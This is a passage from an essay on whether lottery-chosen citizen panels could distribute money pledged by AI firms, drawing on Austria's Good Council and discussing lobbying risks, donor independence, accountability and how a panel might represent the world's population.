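A lottery makes it hard to win over decision-makers in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Panel members also don't run for election, and most will never need a job from the firm. Once chosen, however, they become attractive targets. Each member of the Good Council had, on average, half a million euros to direct. If a panel of the same size directed $8.35 billion, the average would be $167 million, and a charity, a company or a government might try very hard to influence one vote. A panel could keep its members' names secret until it had decided, and forbid private contact with applicants. Neither rule would stop members from trading support among themselves, as some apparently did in Salzburg.

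A panel that meets once can't learn from its mistakes or stop funding a project that fails in its second year. Later panels could do both, but if the donor could cancel the next one, members would have a reason to avoid upsetting the donor. An AI firm could prevent this by putting several years of funding in escrow at the start and having someone else convene each panel.

Critics can fairly object that voters can neither choose nor remove the members. The same is true of a conversion foundation's directors, but panel members serve for only a few months. A panel also has more discretion than a formula, so it can respond to local job losses but may overlook a town that none of its members has heard of.

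#### Whose residents count

The Good Council drew its members from Austria, and Fundraising-Magazin describes the projects they chose as Austrian. If malaria prevention saves a life for about $5,000, the money the council gave away could have saved about 5,000 people in poorer countries. Unlike Engelhorn, OpenAI has promised to benefit the whole world. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit acknowledged that AI affects everyone, yet it gathered its evidence in the United States, mainly in California.

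A 50-seat panel that represented humanity by population would have about nine members from India, nine from China, two from the United States and usually none from Austria. No register lists the world's adults, so the organisers would have to find people through local censuses or door to door. Some governments might also pressure their citizens on the panel, and a member from a country with no free press could hardly report it.

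Separate national panels would avoid some of these difficulties, but somebody would first have to divide the money between countries. If it were divided by population, India's panel would get more than four times as much as the American one. American politicians, who regulate most of the firms that might make such a pledge, would probably object.
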